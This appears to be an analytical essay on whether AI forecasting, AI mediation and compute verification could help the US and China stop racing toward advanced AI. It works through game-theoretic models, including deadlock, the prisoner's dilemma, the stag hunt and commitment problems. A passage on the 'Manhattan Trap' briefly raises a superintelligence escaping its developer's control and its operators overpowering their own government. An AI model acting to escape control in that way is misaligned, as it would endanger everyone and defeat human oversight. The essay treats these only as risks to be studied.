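# Why better information and verification may not end AI races: the skeptical arguments

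## What information and verification are expected to do, and what skeptics deny

In an AI race, states or state-backed developers compete to reach more capable AI first, and each gives up some safety for speed. The main contestants are the United States and China. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that leaders in both governments have indicated that they see their countries in an arms race. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, in part because China might not pause too.

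Many proposals for slowing the AI race assume that rival governments might prefer to hold back if each could see what the other was doing and foresee where the race was heading, and that advanced AI may itself make this possible. Skeptics doubt that ignorance keeps the race going. They argue that rivals race because they want different things, cannot rely on each other's future conduct, or weigh the dangers differently, and that better information would not change this.

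### The hopeful argument

The most detailed account of the tools comes from *Design sketches* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It begins with forecasting. An official could ask in ordinary language what would follow if the country halted its largest training runs for a year. The system would turn the question into several precise ones that later events can settle, look up comparable past cases and return probabilities. A companion tool would simulate the scenario hundreds of times, with AI systems playing the main actors, and report where a small change changed the outcome. Forethought rates current systems as comparable to strong human forecasters, but with inconsistent calibration, and warns that past cases help least with some of the most important questions. An AI race surely raises such questions, because it aims to build something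 without precedent.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how AI could help parties negotiate, verify and enforce deals. Each party would confide in an AI delegate, and the delegates would bargain through a neutral mediator that can receive private information without passing it on. For example, a government could tell the mediator that it would accept a cap on training in return for access to chips, without revealing this to its rival. After a deal, an AI auditor acceptable to both sides would examine one side's confidential records, answer only the questions in its contract, and state how far it trusted the access it got. The data would then be deleted from its servers. Disputes would go to an AI adjudicator, which could release or withhold money that the parties had put in escrow.

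Forethought claims that something like these tools may be close to necessary for a safe transition, since competitive pressure otherwise pushes developers to go as fast as possible. It also acknowledges limits. Better coordination would let the parties choose caution, assuming that caution is the collectively rational response. The security that high-stakes negotiation needs does not yet exist, and diplomacy will probably adopt the tools more slowly than business. Arbitration is useful only if courts enforce the rulings or the contract enforces itself. No such court exists between great powers, so an AI treaty would have to enforce itself.

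A bolder version of the hope addresses that gap by making AI systems the enforcers. On this account, states keep armies because a state that disarms has only its neighbours' word that they will not take advantage. Citizens avoid this problem because police and courts enforce their contracts, and the American states avoided it by giving control of force to a federal government. Great powers have never had an institution they would trust with such a role. They might trust an AI system that controlled weapons under fixed rules, particularly if they had trained it jointly or could examine its inner workings. They would not need perfect proof that it would behave well, as long as the agreement looked better than the risk of continuing to race. The weak point is timing, because fast technical change makes such a settlement more valuable but also gives one side the chance to win outright before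 anyone has built the enforcer.

Work on verification is less speculative. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, concludes that states could eventually check large-scale AI development in six largely independent ways, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes and ordinary espionage. The technical methods still need substantial research before they could withstand a determined cheat, but those that rely on people could start with little preparation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) adds that the feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether the parties are able to tell if the others comply. Skeptics would accept that it can, but they dispute how often it does.

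### Knowing, checking and enforcing

People use "information" and "verification" to mean several different activities, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. Suppose the United States and China agree to a fixed limit on the compute (total computation) used to train any one model, and each agrees to declare all its large training runs in advance.

Information, the broadest term, covers anything that changes a government's beliefs about the technology, the rival's abilities and aims, or the rival's conduct under the agreement. An AI-generated assessment is a forecast, risk estimate or intelligence judgment that comes mainly from an AI system and goes to a decision-maker. For example, an AI system might estimate that a training run of twice the permitted size has a 4 per cent chance of producing an uncontrollable model. That estimate helps a government decide whether the limit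 is worth having, but it doesn't show whether the rival is complying.

Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* explains how arms control specialists use the two terms. Monitoring is gathering data that bear on an obligation, which here means power readings, chip logs and satellite pictures of data centres. Verification is judging from those data whether a party is complying, and governments make that judgment at the political level. For example, someone has to decide what an unexplained week of full power at a site in Texas means. Inspectors in the field traditionally report an "ambiguity" and leave the word "violation" to their governments. According to Baker and colleagues, the judgment has to cover both whether declared runs match their declarations and whether there might be undeclared runs, in known or hidden data centres.

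Governments do not require verification to provide certainty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. How much doubt to accept is a political choice. An essay in War on the Rocks describes the test-ban negotiations of 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number came from seismology. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests.

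Enforcement means rewarding states that keep the limit and penalizing those that break it, either after verification produces a finding or in anticipation of one. Technical reports often leave enforcement aside, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) does explicitly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a design in which special hardware in AI chips lets each state show that it complies. That design leaves punishment to the other states, which would probably respond to a violation by no longer complying themselves. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want the hardware to also block forbidden computations outright. This would combine monitoring with enforcement, but only on chips that contain the hardware.

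### Why rational rivals pay for conflict

The standard theory of why rivals fail to strike a deal comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when war is costly and some settlement should therefore exist that both sides prefer to fighting. For example, two states might dispute territory worth 100. The stronger side has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, which would destroy a tenth of the territory's value, leaving 90. It can then expect 72 from fighting, and the weaker side can expect 18. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger side between 72 and 82 leaves both better off, so an explanation of war has to show why the two sides fail to agree on one.

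Private information is one reason rivals may fail to reach a deal. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does and gains by exaggerating them, so talk alone cannot settle what the division should be. Another reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both would like fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now. A third possible reason is that the stake, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Fearon finds this the least convincing, since rivals can usually add side payments or draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and reduces indivisibility to a commitment problem, because even then there are agreements that both sides prefer to fighting, but neither can be sure the other will abide by them.

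The hopeful programme addresses some of these problems better than others. Forecasts, audits and mediators mainly help with private information, and they solve that problem only partly. Forethought acknowledges that, because of known impossibility theorems, a party will sometimes benefit from misleading the mediator. Evidence that a party cannot fake is more useful than anything it confides, so monitoring matters more to the hopeful case than clever negotiation does. A search for deals may make stakes that look indivisible easier to divide. For commitment problems, monitoring can expose a broken promise, but the motive for breaking it remains unless exposure brings a serious penalty.

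The theory is about war, so applying it to races also requires care. Rivals can race for decades without ever coming close to fighting. Fearon argues that the lack of any authority above states does not by itself explain why they fight, but allows that it may well foster arms races.

### The skeptical case in eight premises

A Hoover Institution paper on AI regulation separates a verification problem from a self-interest problem. Limits on frontier AI development are harder to verify than limits on earlier technologies, and states will in any case comply in ways that suit them. Better tools address only the verification problem. The full skeptical case has eight premises.

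1. Interests conflict. At least one side would rather race than see both hold back, however much it knows. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, apply this to China: a country that is behind in AI models and chips gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up.

2. Promises do not bind. A state that wins a decisive lead can drop any treaty it signed on the way, because nobody is left who could make it pay. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to AI and treats this as the graver of his two main problems.

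3. Leaders differ on risk. Two of them can accept the same estimate of catastrophe, and the one who dreads a rival's victory more will carry on where the other stops.

4. Information can inflame. A government that learns how close its rival has come may speed up. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs games in which an AI that discloses facts in order to help a defender leaves that defender worse off than with no AI at all.

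5. Assessments go unused. Leaders may not read them, or may not believe them. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay on forecasting, states flatly that judgmental forecasting has failed to take hold. Forethought observes that somebody inside an organisation has to stake a reputation on such a tool before anyone else will use it.

6. Inspection exposes secrets. The access that would prove compliance also shows the inspecting side things that it can exploit.

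7. Compliance leaves breakout possible. A state can keep every rule and still stand a short dash away from the forbidden capability. In the model of Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret dash would succeed sooner the longer both sides have complied.

8. Deals need political will first. Chatham House describes a "geopolitical deadlock" between Washington and Beijing and thinks that durable governance may emerge only in response to a crisis. In US–Russian arms control, Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, found that success in settling compliance disputes often turned on politics and not on technology.

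The skeptical case does not require all eight premises to be true, and in a given case some of them exclude each other. If one side would rather race than see both stop, there will be no agreement to break, so the second premise matters only where the first is false. Similarly, a forecast that no leader reads cannot provoke any of them. Skeptics can therefore be right about a particular race for several separate reasons. This strengthens their position, but it may also tempt them to switch to another premise whenever one fails. A failed agreement supports the skeptical case only if the record shows which of the eight premises explains the failure.

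### A strong thesis and a moderate one

Skeptics differ in how much they conclude. The strong thesis is that information and verification do not help end races. The moderate thesis is that they help only when other conditions already hold: both sides prefer joint restraint to a joint race, there would be time to respond to a breach, and leaders are willing to act on what they learn. Dodge and Hochberg come close to the strong thesis. They argue that AI is a general-purpose capability that cannot be counted and capped the way treaties count and cap weapons, and that the real contest is over chips, factories and talent.

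Formal work already provides evidence against the strong thesis. In Gan's model, two countries can sustain a pause as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither of them more than it gains from cooperating. With one set of illustrative numbers, the pause is sustainable for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause unsustainable from the start. The payoffs are assumed, so the exact durations mean little, but reducing the cost of monitoring clearly makes a pause easier to sustain in the model. The model also fits the moderate thesis well, because it assumes that both countries gain from restraint, and a mutual race remains a possible outcome even with good monitoring.

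*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models four strategic situations in a race to superintelligence. Only one is a matter of trust, in which each state would pause if it could be sure the other would too. Supporters of a treaty sometimes make a similar point. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say?* argues that negotiations produce strong treaties when countries have clear and largely shared goals.

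So the moderate thesis is the one that needs testing. It depends on the word "already", and it fails if information can create the conditions it is supposed to require. Roussel and colleagues allow for this possibility. In their account, governments act on how bad they believe a loss of control would be, so a convincing warning could change what a state wants as well as what it knows. Inspections might likewise build the trust that skeptics expect to come first. The most useful historical cases are those in which knowledge or access improved while the politics stayed hostile. The missile gap, Open Skies, the inspections in Iraq and the nuclear deal with Iran all fit that description at least in part.

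## Conflicting interests between rivals who know everything

Suppose forecasting and monitoring tools worked perfectly, so that the United States and China both knew how dangerous the technology was, what the other was doing, and what each stood to gain or lose. The first premise of the skeptical case is that they might race anyway, because at least one of them would still want to. That depends on how each state ranks four outcomes: racing alone, both racing, both pausing, and pausing alone. Scholars of international cooperation have long held that issues differ in this strategic structure and that these differences affect the prospects for agreement, as Fearon recounts in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*.

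### Three games

The table gives three possible rankings. Both states have the same preferences, both know this, and a higher number is better.

| What a state gets | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival pauses | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Both pause | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a deadlock, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, and it also prefers a mutual race to a mutual pause. Better information about the rival changes nothing, since neither side is racing out of ignorance. A verified treaty with a penalty of 3 points would cut the payoff from racing alone from 4 points to 1, which is less than the 2 points from a joint pause. But states choose which treaties to join, and neither would sign one that gives it 2 points when it can get 3 from a mutual race. The race ends only if the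 payoffs change. New information about the technology could change them, but these two states already have all of it.

The prisoner's dilemma also rewards racing whatever the rival does, but here both states would prefer a joint pause (3 points) to the race they end up in (2 points). Knowing that the rival has paused does not help, because a state scores highest by racing while its rival pauses. Monitoring alone is therefore useless if the states play only once, but a treaty that adds a penalty can work, and both governments would sign it. If a state caught cheating loses 2 points, inspectors need a better than even chance of catching it for the expected penalty to exceed the 1 point gained by cheating. If the states play repeatedly, the penalty can simply be the end of the pause. A cheat then gains 1 point once and loses 1 point in every later round, so the pause holds as long as each state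 values the next round at least half as much as the present one. The temptation to cheat remains throughout, and the race resumes if enforcement lapses.

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In this game, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Monitoring can be enough, even without a penalty. If a state thinks its rival will pause with probability *q*, it expects 4*q* + (1 − *q*) from pausing and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing, so it pauses when *q* is above one half. But knowing each other's preferences does not guarantee a pause, because a mutual race is also a Nash equilibrium, in which neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. Two states that are already racing would have to stop together, or one would have to stop first and trust the other to follow.

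### Why a deadlock should be open to a deal

Fearon disputes that rational states can be in a deadlock at all, because war harms both sides, which leaves room for a settlement both would prefer. By the same reasoning, two states that expect a reckless AI race to leave one with 60 per cent of the influence and the other with 40 could agree to that split without racing recklessly. Conflicting interests explain why each state wants the larger share, but not why they fail to agree.

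The result assumes that both sides recognize that there is one true probability of each side winning, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the stakes are divisible. Fully informed rivals meet the first assumption, and Fearon thinks the other two usually hold.

Fearon allows an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake, which hardly any do. But a state that races to build AI benefits along the way, from revenue, medicines and weapons. In the deadlock in the table, the two states get 6 points between them by racing and only 4 by pausing, so no payment from one to the other could make both prefer the pause. Skeptics who believe that the AI race has this form must accept that it leaves both countries better off than a pause would, which is hard to reconcile with a serious fear of catastrophe. Even then, both states might prefer a third option that the table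 leaves out, such as a slower race with shared safety tests.

In a more plausible deadlock, only one side prefers to race. Suppose that if both race, the leader gets 3 and the laggard 0, while if both pause, the leader gets 2 and the laggard 3. The leader refuses to pause. But the pause is worth 5 points in total and the race only 3, so the laggard can pay the leader to agree. Any payment above 1 makes the leader prefer the pause, and any payment below 3 leaves the laggard better off than racing. With a payment of 2, the leader ends up with 4 and the laggard with 1.

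States do sometimes make such payments. *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, by Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay, describes how the World Trade Organization ruled against American cotton subsidies in 2008. The United States kept the subsidies by agreeing to pay Brazil 147 million dollars a year. In the paper's formal model, two fully informed states that can pay each other freely always settle on the policy with the largest joint gain, and their relative power affects only who pays and how much. Without payments, they generally settle on a policy with a smaller joint gain.

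Several obstacles could keep anyone from offering the leader compensation for holding back. The laggard may have little that the leader wants, and what the leader does want, such as chips or minerals, may strengthen the leader in the next contest. Compensating one state for holding back also gives others a reason to threaten to race. Domestic politics can rule out a bargain that otherwise looks sensible. Fearon notes that President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it, but the two countries went to war that year. He adds that nationalism has made it harder for leaders to trade territory than it was for the princes of earlier centuries.

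Better information would remove one more obstacle to a deal. In Kennard and colleagues' model, a state that doesn't know how much its rival values a concession may insist on terms that the rival would accept only if it valued the concession very highly. If the rival values it less, the deal fails. An AI mediator that learned how much each side really values the concession could help.

It would do less to help the two sides believe each other. The leader could take a full payment at the start and then resume racing, while a laggard paying in instalments could stop paying once it had caught up. Kennard and colleagues find that payments can offset a moderate shift in power, but that the parties cannot afford a payment that would offset a large enough one. In such a case the obstacle is the lack of a binding promise, and the conflict of interests only determines the price. The first premise is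 therefore weaker by itself than skeptics often suppose. It explains a race on its own only if racing is worth more to the two states together than not racing, or if the loser has no acceptable way to pay.

### Which game the AI race is

Several writers have modelled the AI race, but they disagree about which game describes it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but each side sabotages the other instead. Fear of breakthrough weapons and pre-emptive strikes worsens the dilemma, while growing shared risks could create room for cooperation.

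In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when one game turns into another. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most work of economic or military importance. In their model, two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets a smaller amount *B*. If either accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, representing the risk of catastrophe. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to finish first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of finishing first is *x*, which is below one half.

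The temptation to accelerate alone is therefore (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the extra chance of winning times how much more winning is worth than losing. If this exceeds *c*, the harm from a catastrophe, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what the report calls a coordination game, with outcomes ranked as in a stag hunt. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the temptation is 16, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is 10 and a stag hunt when *c* is 25. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a shared belief in grave risks could align the two countries' incentives, but that they would still need verification because in every version of the game a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to.

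Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, objects that this describes the choice before a race begins. Once a rival is about to deploy, a country is exposed to the catastrophe whether it waits or not. Because the risk is the same either way, even an enormous risk deters nobody. The same holds in the RAND example, where a country whose rival accelerates gets 60 − *c* by accelerating and 44 − *c* by holding back, so accelerating is better by 16 however large *c* is. Fear of catastrophe can therefore keep a joint pause stable, but it cannot stop two countries that each expect the other to continue.

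One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize, which amounts to a side payment from winner to loser. In the RAND example, moving 20 points from the winner to the loser cuts the temptation from 16 to 8. With a catastrophe cost of 10, that is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, if the loser can count on the winner to pay.

None of this allows for a deadlock, in which both countries prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. In the one-shot RAND game, two countries that both accelerate have the same chances as two that both hold back, but they also bear the cost *c*, so a mutual race is always worse. A deadlock is possible in the report's repeated version, where the countries earn interim returns until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the catastrophe cost is 10, and mutual acceleration earns each country 2 points more per round than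 mutual restraint until then. The extra returns are worth 1.8 a round (0.9 × 2) and the added risk subtracts 1 (0.1 × 10), so both prefer to race. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier to sustain when restraint brings higher interim returns. But developers sell each new model as they go, so racing seems at least as likely to bring the higher returns.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly everything, is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. It starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and care above all about survival. If so, the paper argues, a rival might attack before the project was finished. A system that could defeat great powers would also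 be an existential threat to its developer if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, reverses these last two numbers, which would make restraint the best choice in every case.) With the payoffs given here, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore believe that imperfect verification would be enough and that a treaty would hardly need enforcement.

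The argument works well if one accepts both assumptions. But Katzke and Futerman do not defend them, and the second excludes states that want dominance for its own sake, which are the states skeptics worry about. A government might also doubt that superintelligence would be so decisive, and race for ordinary commercial and military gains. Grace (2026) argues more modestly in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that it is not clear that going fast is good for the racer, even from a selfish standpoint.

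An online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about states. It responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot work for AGI unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%", because a country that pauses has nothing to retaliate with. The essay assigns a value of zero to neither side building. A side that builds alone either wins, or loses control of its AI and brings disaster on everyone. Building alone is therefore better than neither side building only if the chance of disaster is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is how bad the disaster would be. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is indeed 50 per cent. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. Above the threshold, the race is a stag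 hunt, in which neither side gains by building if the other holds off.

Below that level of risk, the essay finds a prisoner's dilemma, but only because it assumes that losing is exactly as bad as winning is good. It acknowledges in a footnote that if losing is less bad than that, a deadlock appears at low risk. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing costs 4 and disaster costs 90. If the chance of disaster is below about 3 per cent, both sides prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause, which is a deadlock. Between 3 and 10 per cent they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10 per cent they are in a stag hunt. So the same two countries could be in any of the three games depending on the chance of disaster, and they could learn which from a good forecast of it. A second footnote adds that if one side is favoured to win, that side alone can have deadlock preferences. This is the one-sided case that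 a payment might fix.

### Four worlds and an assumption about pausing

Roussel and colleagues model a race between unequal rivals. The model has four variables: the capability gap between frontrunner and laggard, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence (measured against a safe win, which counts as 1), and uncertainty about whether anyone can build it. Each state either pauses, which carries no risk, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. That figure draws on surveys of AI researchers, one of which covered more than 2,700 people. Between 38 and 51 per cent of its respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes this severe, which supports the general magnitude of the figure better than its exact value.

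The model produces four worlds. In Safe Harmony, both states fear catastrophe so much that they pause. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, a mutual race is the only stable outcome. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. Monitoring helps most in Trust, whereas in Subversion it would mainly confirm to the frontrunner that its rival was cheating.

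Roussel and colleagues report that Preemption dominates when the two states are close to parity, since a small sprint could then decide the race. Their formulas qualify this. A state that sees its rival pause will also pause if the cost of losing control is above

[*W*(1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) / 0.15] × (rival's chance of winning at equal pace) − 1,

where *W* is the winner's advantage and σ is the uncertainty. In the most competitive setting that they map (*W* = 1 and σ = 0.1), the threshold at exact parity is about 1.6 for both states. If the frontrunner's chance rises to 73 per cent, its own threshold falls to 0.4, but the laggard's rises to 2.8. If catastrophe is 2 times as bad as a safe win is good, a joint pause is therefore stable at exact parity and unstable once one side has that moderate lead. A lead large enough to make the frontrunner stop on its own produces Subversion, where the laggard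 keeps racing. Near-parity makes a race mutual, but widening the gap does not by itself bring a joint pause closer.

Changes in the other two variables could make a race easier to avoid. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the parity threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has almost the same effect, because neither state can then be confident that a sprint would succeed. But a forecast that convinced both governments that superintelligence was within reach would raise the threshold.

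Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a pause more likely. They cite public letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. This evidence is mixed, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and signing a declaration requires a government to give up much less than pausing would.

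As in the one-shot RAND game, both states in this model always prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, because a pause removes the risk of catastrophe without changing the frontrunner's chance of winning. A real moratorium would probably be worse for the frontrunner, since its lead might shrink as the laggard caught up and the prize would be delayed. If so, the frontrunner might well prefer to race, and the deadlock that the model excludes would return. Skeptics and these modellers therefore disagree largely about whether a treaty could be designed to preserve the frontrunner's position during a pause or compensate it for the loss.

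### Telling the games apart

A state whose rival is racing will race in all three games, so the fact that two countries are racing cannot show which game they are in. People who think a pause is hopeless often cite the race as evidence. Roussel and colleagues mention an example from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which points to Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu's plans for superintelligence and more than 53 billion dollars in investments.

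The games differ in how a state would respond to a rival's pause or a treaty offer. If its rival visibly paused, a state in a stag hunt would pause too, while a state in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock would keep racing. If the rival offered a treaty with reliable inspection and real penalties, a state in a prisoner's dilemma would accept. A state in a deadlock would refuse or ask for payment, and asking for payment would show that it was open to a deal.

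Governments' statements are a poor guide to which game they are in. A government in a deadlock has good reason to claim that only its rival's conduct keeps it from pausing, since this shifts the blame without requiring it to give anything up. Vance's answer that the United States might not pause because China might not was compatible with a stag hunt, but a government in either of the other games could have given it too. Refusals can also mislead, because a state that wants a pause may still reject inspectors to protect its secrets.

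An experiment suggests caution about small reciprocal steps, even though they look like a better test. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. An unsafe move earned more immediately and advanced the player by 1.5 steps instead of 1, but it added to that player's own risk of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe move. An analysis not planned in advance found that players were more likely to choose it after their opponent had just done so, and also when they were falling behind.

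These players were not governments, and only they bore the risk, but they matched their opponents' moves even though the immediate rewards always favoured speed. Similarly, two states that answered each other's small concessions might be in a stag hunt, or they might only be copying each other for a while in a game that rewards racing. A state's agreement to a treaty that was likely to detect and punish its own cheating would be stronger evidence of a stag hunt.

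## The security dilemma and promises that do not bind

Two states that both want a pause may still race, because each one's precautions frighten the other. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, compares states with the hunters in a stag hunt and argues that states have more trouble cooperating. A government that is content today may want more later, and its leaders cannot bind their successors or even themselves. States also face a security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, so the others respond in kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies, whatever Britain intended. Similarly, an AI system that searches a country's own networks for weaknesses to repair can find weaknesses in a rival's.

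### Attack, defense and telling them apart

In Jervis's account, the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defense has the advantage. Suppose a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces with 50 cents. If the rival spends another $100 million, the state responds with $50 million, the rival then adds $25 million, and the race dies out. If each response has to be one and a half times as large as the last, spending grows from $100 million to $150 million and then to $225 million. In a crisis, if whoever strikes first is likely to win, two frightened states may each attack to forestall the other.

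The other variable is whether defensive measures look different from offensive ones. A fortress cannot advance, so a state that builds only fortresses protects itself without threatening anyone. Peaceful states can then recognize each other, and a state that starts building for attack gives warning. Jervis thinks that a defensive advantage only eases the dilemma, whereas a clear distinction between offense and defense comes close to abolishing it. But many weapons serve both purposes. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive.

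| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offense and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A milder dilemma: both sides may be able to feel secure |
| **Offense and defense look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; its preparation gives warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis places most of history in the upper right cell. Europe before 1914 came closest to the upper left, largely because its leaders expected quick, decisive offensives when trenches and machine guns actually gave defense an overwhelming advantage. Had they known this, Jervis argues, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than for enemy territory, although war might have broken out anyway. This example supports the hopeful side of the argument, because a good assessment of military technology could have eased the dilemma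 without changing what any government wanted.

### Where frontier AI falls

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, does badly on the second variable because it is hard to tell whether a system is meant for defense or offense. In a RAND volume, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe argue that military and civilian uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. An inspector who can't tell whether a model serves a bank or an army probably can't tell whether the army wants it for defense. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognizable, for example by giving them distinct hardware. This could help, but a state planning a surprise attack would have a strong reason to leave its systems unmarked.

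Researchers disagree about whether AI favours attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects the reasons for thinking that it does. AI might help to invent biological weapons, find the submarines and mobile launchers on which nuclear retaliation depends, or run an impenetrable missile defence.

Fearon, writing in the RAND volume, doubts that AI could make a nuclear first strike safe. The defender can use decoys, move its launchers at random, disconnect their controls from outside networks and deliver bombs by other means, such as smuggling. Fearon guesses that AI would favor defense in conventional war, because attackers must cross open ground, which better targeting makes more dangerous. Cyber intrusions would also leave both sides unsure whether their own systems worked, which should discourage ambitious operations.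 Fearon makes an exception for a state that could clear its own systems of intruders while disabling its rival's communications.

Rendall and colleagues reply that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence, and it applies equally to confidence that attack will win. If Fearon is right, the AI race belongs in the upper right cell of the table, and the rivals could tolerate much of each other's progress. If Fearon is wrong, it belongs in the upper left. Governments will act on their beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage, as they did in 1914.

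### What monitoring can and cannot show

A government wants to know what its rival can do, what it wants now, and what it will want in future. Monitoring is best at showing capabilities. Chip counts, power readings and records of training runs are imperfect evidence of what a state could build.

A state's present intentions can only be inferred indirectly, usually by asking whether it has more capability than it needs for defense. Jervis recounts that in January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defensive reasons. Chamberlain replied that no combination of powers could successfully attack Germany any more, and asked what the further arms were for. His inference was sound, but Jervis warns that such inferences often fail because states underestimate how threatening they look to others. This test is even harder to apply to AI, because no one can say how much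 AI capability a country needs for defense, and a state can explain almost any amount by pointing to commerce or medicine.

Inspectors cannot verify a government's future intentions, because those intentions do not exist yet. Inspectors who had read every government document in Washington in early 2024 could not have learned that a new president would revoke Biden's order on AI safety a year later. Gaining power may also change what a government wants, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls the type shift problem. A rival may believe that American leaders have no wish to dominate it and still expect them to want to once they can.

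Monitoring a rival's capabilities can make up for not knowing its future intentions, but only if those capabilities change slowly enough for a state to respond. Jervis notes that offensive weapons almost always take a fair amount of time to build. If a state can see them coming, it can wait for its rival's capabilities to change and respond then, whatever the rival's motives turn out to be.

### A bargain that fails with every number known

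If a state cannot count on responding to a change in time, it may act early. Suppose states A and B are competing for a prize worth 1. A would win a contest today with probability 0.7, but with probability 0.4 after B's next advance. A contest lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 whenever it takes place. Both sides know all these numbers.

If A forces a contest today, it can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and B can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If A waits, B will be able to get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 by fighting, so B will concede at most the other 0.5. A therefore fights now, because it expects 0.6 from fighting and could get at most 0.5 by waiting.

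Both would have preferred a deal, such as a division giving A 0.65 and B 0.35, to a contest today. B would willingly promise to accept that division. But once B has advanced, it can get 0.5 by fighting and has no reason to settle for 0.35. A knows this, so it cannot rely on the promise. Better forecasts would not help, because neither side is mistaken about anything.

A fights if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than the combined damage a contest would do to both sides. Here the fall is 0.3 and the combined damage is 0.2. The contest could be a war or an all-out AI race. In a race, the example describes a leader that refuses to pause while its rival catches up. The same rule applies to a state that is behind. If its chance is about to drop from 0.4 to 0.1, it can get 0.3 by fighting now and at most 0.2 by waiting.

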